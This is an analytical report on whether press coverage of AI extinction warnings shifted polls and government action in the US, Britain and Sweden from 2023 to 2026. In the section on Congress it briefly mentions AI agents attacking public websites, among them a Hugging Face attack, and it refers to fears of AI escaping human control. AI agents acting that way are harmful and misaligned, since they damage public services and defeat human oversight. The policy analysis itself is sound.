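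The strength of people's concern shows a similar pattern. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 18 percent were very concerned about the end of the human race. The figure was at least twice as high for each of the 15 other effects of AI on the list, including 63 percent for deepfakes, 54 percent for the loss of privacy, 45 percent for the replacement of jobs and 37 percent for the reinforcement of social biases, the lowest of the 15. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Whatever effect the extinction stories had, people still worried more about present harms and human misuse.

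### News use and attitudes

Pollsters rarely report whether people who follow the news more closely are more afraid of extinction, though this would be the obvious way to connect press coverage with these opinions. YouGov breaks down its April 2026 results by gender, age, race, education, party, income and region, but not by news habits. A few of its other findings do relate to how much people have seen or heard about AI.

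People who say they know a great deal about AI are more worried. In late 2024, 49 percent of them were concerned about extinction, compared with 36 percent of everyone. In April 2023, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Knowledge of AI, including knowledge from the news, might lead to fear, but the results would fit equally well if frightened people read more about AI, or if using a chatbot taught people more than any article did.

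Concern also varied by age. In the second April 2023 poll, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. Young people use AI more. They also tend to follow newspapers and television news much less than older people do, which suggests that traditional news is not the main source of this fear. They may have encountered the idea in short videos, podcasts or films. They may also be more pessimistic in general, since 62 percent of them were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, compared with 29 percent of the oldest group.

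None of these comparisons can show cause, because people choose what they read and which tools they use. Random assignment removes that problem, and YouGov used it once on a question close to the news. Its first poll in April 2023 had told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders wanted a six-month pause because they feared profound risks, and 69 percent supported a pause. To find out whether that description had swayed them, YouGov divided the respondents in its second poll at random among three wordings:

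- With no mention of the letter, 57 percent supported a pause and 22 percent opposed it.
- With the original description of the letter, 61 percent supported it and 19 percent opposed it.
- With the letter and its critics, who said that it overstated the risks, 60 percent supported it and 20 percent opposed it.

Each version went to about 330 people, so the difference in support between any two has a standard error of nearly four points. Support was four points higher among people who read about the technology leaders' fears, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from zero to about eleven points. The critics' reply made no visible difference. Many respondents had presumably already heard about the letter, so one sentence about it would have had less effect on them.

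The larger change was between the two polls, with support under the same wording falling from 69 to 61 percent within days, a drop of about three standard errors. The letter's effect may already have been fading as it left the front pages. But different questions also preceded this one in the second poll, and that may explain the drop instead. Random assignment within the second poll cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

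Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are stronger evidence of causation, but only for effects within a single sitting. To learn whether coverage changes opinion for longer, a pollster could interview the same people before and after a burst of stories and ask what they had seen. That would show whose opinions changed, but people choose how much coverage to watch, so something else about them could explain the change. King, Schneer and White avoided this problem by having news outlets publish on randomly chosen dates. If editors ran explanatory articles about AI risk on such a schedule and their readers were polled each week, the results could answer the question much better than the surveys since 2018.

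## Whether coverage moved governments

News stories about extinction could change policy without changing poll results, because ministers and legislators read the news too. A story can reasonably be credited with an official act if the act followed soon afterwards, the officials mentioned the story, and no other explanation fits equally well.

A hearing, speech or summit shows that officials are paying attention, but only a binding rule can force a company to act. Stanford University's AI Index counted 1,247 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023. Those counts cover AI in any context, and ChatGPT could explain the increase as easily as the extinction warnings could. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often members of Congress or Parliament mention extinction by AI, so the best evidence comes from individual episodes.

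### Washington in 2023

On 30 March 2023, the day after Time published Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay, Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted it at a White House briefing (Asher, 2023, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*). According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Doocy first asked about the pause letter, then quoted the essay's prediction that everyone on Earth would die. People in the room laughed, and Doocy said, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" He attributed the prediction to "an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" and named neither Yudkowsky nor Time.

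The essay had prompted a question from another journalist rather than an official act, despite the close timing. Jean-Pierre said that the White House had seen the pause letter and that "a comprehensive process" was under way. She announced nothing new and mentioned only one policy, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles that the administration had published in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

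The heads of leading AI companies went to the White House in early May 2023. Fortune (2023) traced that meeting to worries that began with teachers' panic over ChatGPT and homework, then spread to falsehoods, copyright and jobs. By that account, officials had reasons to meet the executives that did not depend on fears of extinction.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) is the official record of that spring's best-known hearing, held on 16 May. The witnesses were Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing with a recording in which a software clone of his voice read words written by ChatGPT. The recording, transcribed in Hendrix (2023), *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*, contained warnings about the misuse of personal data, disinformation and inequality, which are all present harms. Blumenthal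 had evidently tried ChatGPT himself, so he did not need press coverage to know that it was impressive.

Blumenthal quoted an old statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own long-term nightmare. Altman responded about jobs, saying he was "very optimistic about how great the jobs of the future will be", as CNN (2023) reported. Marcus told the senators that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then gave the answer that made headlines, including in CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023), "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

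Blumenthal took the extinction claim from Altman's 2015 writing, not from that spring's news coverage. The hearing also covered the pause letter, and Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. But the senators who ran the hearing cared more about other issues. Senator Josh Hawley's office highlighted elections and company liability in its own account, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023).

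Senators could also hear the warnings directly. In July the same subcommittee questioned Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, all of whom had signed the extinction statement two months earlier. Senator Richard Blumenthal told the hearing that "the future is not science fiction or fantasy", according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. If the three witnesses persuaded anyone, it is impossible to separate the effect of their testimony from that of the news stories about them.

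Congress passed no general law on advanced AI that year. The nearest thing to a binding rule was President Biden's executive order of 30 October, which required developers to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, later said that the president had seen fake AI images of himself and had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

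### Britain's taskforce and summit

Britain had the shortest path from an article to an official post. On 13 April 2023 the Financial Times published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. He wrote that a few companies were racing, without democratic oversight, to build a superintelligence that could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. He thought governments would probably take notice only after a catastrophe. On 18 June the British government put him in charge of its AI taskforce.

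The essay did not lead the government to create the taskforce, which had been announced in March, a month before the essay appeared. On 24 April the government gave the taskforce £100 million, partly to help Britain build and use advanced AI models itself. The essay may help explain why ministers chose Hogarth as chairman and why the taskforce then concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced systems. But he was a plausible choice anyway, since he had co-written a widely read annual report on AI since 2018 and had invested in more than 50 AI companies, including Anthropic. When the government announced his appointment, it stressed his expertise and business experience. The essay, published in the Financial Times, had at least made his views public before he was appointed.

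Prime Minister Rishi Sunak came closer than any other leader to citing the coverage. After the extinction statement appeared on 30 May, he said people would be concerned by "the reports that AI poses existential risks", and that he wanted to reassure them that the government was looking at the matter carefully. On 7 June, he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety.

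Sunak might have acted the same way without any news coverage of the statement, because three executives who signed it had already briefed him in private. On 24 May, six days before the statement, he met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. His office said afterwards that they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The coverage may still have mattered, because it gave him a worried public to reassure. Sunak also had a motive that had little to do with safety, since a summit would give Britain a leading role in a technology dominated by American and Chinese companies.

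The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. It acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not binding, and the companies' promise to let governments test new models was voluntary. A week before the summit, Sunak had said that Britain would not rush to regulate. His government had taken the same position in a policy paper published on the same day as Yudkowsky's essay.

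Britain's taskforce became a permanent institute with its own staff and budget, and it still tests advanced models. Of the official acts in 2023, this is the one that the extinction warnings most plausibly influenced, though there is a stronger case for crediting the people who gave the warnings than the outlets that published them.

### Opinion pages in Sweden

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers in Sweden, examined who was leading the public debate on AI. The researchers searched the opinion sections of leading newspapers from 2000 to 25 October 2023, found 318 articles that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were really about it. Academics wrote 31 of these and politicians 14. Three coders, from economics, computer science and political science, divided up the articles and judged whether each one's main argument concerned a long-term risk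 (hypothetical or existential), a short-term risk (concrete and near) or no risk.

| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and academia together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Nongovernmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |

The politicians' row adds up to 12 articles, not 14, and three other rows are off by one or two. These errors don't affect the main result, that no politician wrote an article mainly about long-term risk.

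The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. Among articles about risk, those on short-term dangers increased more than those on long-term ones. One mathematician wrote four of the eleven articles on long-term dangers, and no computer scientist wrote any. In February 2023, an article in Göteborgs-Posten accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later, the same newspaper published an article titled, in translation, "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". The computer scientist Moa Johansson co-wrote both this second article and the study, so another member of the research team classified the article.

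None of the 14 articles Swedish politicians had written by October 2023 discussed extinction, which is weak evidence that coverage of the subject had not moved them. The articles are very few, some were written before that spring's warnings, and a party can change its policy without telling a newspaper. Still, the politicians' silence is unusual for Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues cite earlier research which found that in the 1980s and 1990s Swedish voters followed the parties' opinions on computers and robots, and not the reverse. On AI, academics had taken over much of the parties' role in the debate.

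The warnings had not come to dominate lawmaking. Sweden's binding rules on AI come from the European Union, whose Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024. The European Commission had proposed the act in April 2021, nearly two years before the pause letter, so the warnings cannot have started it. Legislators did add duties for the most capable general-purpose models during negotiations in 2023, but ChatGPT, which the original proposal had not anticipated, gave them an obvious reason to do so.

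### Congress after Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 the official response was much faster. Jacob Coxon posted his thread on a Tuesday, and the next day Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. By Friday dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had asked for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly wrote that "Washington needs to wake up", as quoted in *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (Reuters, 2026).

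The timing fits, and the members were almost certainly responding to the warnings, but it is less clear whether they were responding to news coverage. Luna, Kelly and others replied on X, where they could have read Coxon's and Evan Hubinger's posts directly. Television may have mattered more for what followed, because legislators could tell from it that their voters had heard the warning too.

The bills themselves were mostly older than the thread:

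| Sponsors | What the bill would do | Proposed before the thread? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control | Yes |
| Obernolte and Trahan | Make large developers publish safety plans, and override state laws on AI development for three years | Yes |
| Lieu and Moran | Require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Yes |
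| Thune and Klobuchar | Unpublished in mid-September, but based on a bill from the previous Congress | In part |
| Sanders and Casar | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | No |
| Kennedy | Require a kill switch | No |

Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, wrote that the warnings had "breathed new life" into existing proposals. Coxon's thread seems to have added urgency to a debate Congress was already having. In June, PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) attributed a series of Democratic bills to pressure from voters worried about AI's impact on their communities. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described the party as split that same week between compromise with Republicans and sweeping regulation.

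Documented incidents are the most serious rival explanation. In their letter demanding a vote on their bill, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that AI agents' attacks on public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do, and they did not cite Coxon or Hubinger. However, the attack on Hugging Face took place in July, and the rush to respond came in September, within three days of the thread. Incidents alone do not explain that delay very well, although Congress is usually away in August. Most likely, the warning was believable because of the incidents and made responding to them seem urgent.

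Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested more cynically that the real reason OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a slowdown might be how fast they were spending money. That could explain why the chief executives spoke up, but it cannot explain the first reaction in Congress. The executives spoke on 12 September, the day after Solender reported that dozens of members were already calling for action.

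Senators could also hear from researchers directly. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported plans for a bipartisan meeting on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Senators who attended would have learned more about that attack than most television viewers could from the news.

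A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. The Democrat still supported a special committee on AI, because its staff could "do that work for me".

### From alarm to stalemate

On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Six days later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, described the chance of action before the November elections as essentially gone. By 29 September the talks had stopped. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) reported that Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had told them the two parties did not agree on the bill.

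Timing was part of the reason, because when Coxon posted, the House had only four working days left before the election. Many Republican leaders also did not want a law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quoted House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that the companies could "self-regulate" and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Several Republican senators said that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, in the middle of the television coverage. The AI-related bill that Johnson planned to bring to a vote that week dealt narrowly with data centres.

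President Trump was firmer still. He called the warnings a hoax and, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. On 29 September he promised to "never stifle" the technology, then had lunch at the White House with Amodei, Musk, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and other executives. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, reported that Trump and the companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews of AI. Johnson had said two weeks earlier, while answering questions about the warnings, that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to such a meeting. The warnings therefore probably helped produce an official act, but the agreement let the companies police themselves.

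Trump's refusal is easier to explain by his advisers and earlier record than by news coverage. AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) named Huang and David Sacks as the people advising him, and gave competition with China and the economy's growing dependence on AI as his reasons. A slowdown would reduce demand for the chips that Huang's company sells. If lobbying explains any decision that month, it is more likely to be Trump's refusal than the bills in Congress.

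One hearing resulted directly from the episode. On 5 October, Coxon and other former insiders testified before the New York City Council (Gioino 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google also appeared before the council and could not say how large the risk was. The council would very probably not have invited Coxon a month earlier, when hardly anyone had heard of him. But a city has little power over how companies train their models.

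The Democrats won control of Congress in November. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quoted Sanders's remark to CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country". He had an interest in saying so, and candidates who talked about AI could have meant electricity bills or jobs rather than existential risk. Investors and technology executives, meanwhile, had pledged more than $100 million since August 2025 to Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates who favour light regulation.

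In early December the safety bills were still in committee. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reported that Democrats wanted to act in the new Congress, and mentioned rogue cyberattacks and the fear that AI might escape human control. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio had told Solender in September that regulating AI was "so straightforward" compared with fixing the national debt. By December he was planning one large bill for the new Congress on the electricity costs, water use and secrecy of data centres.
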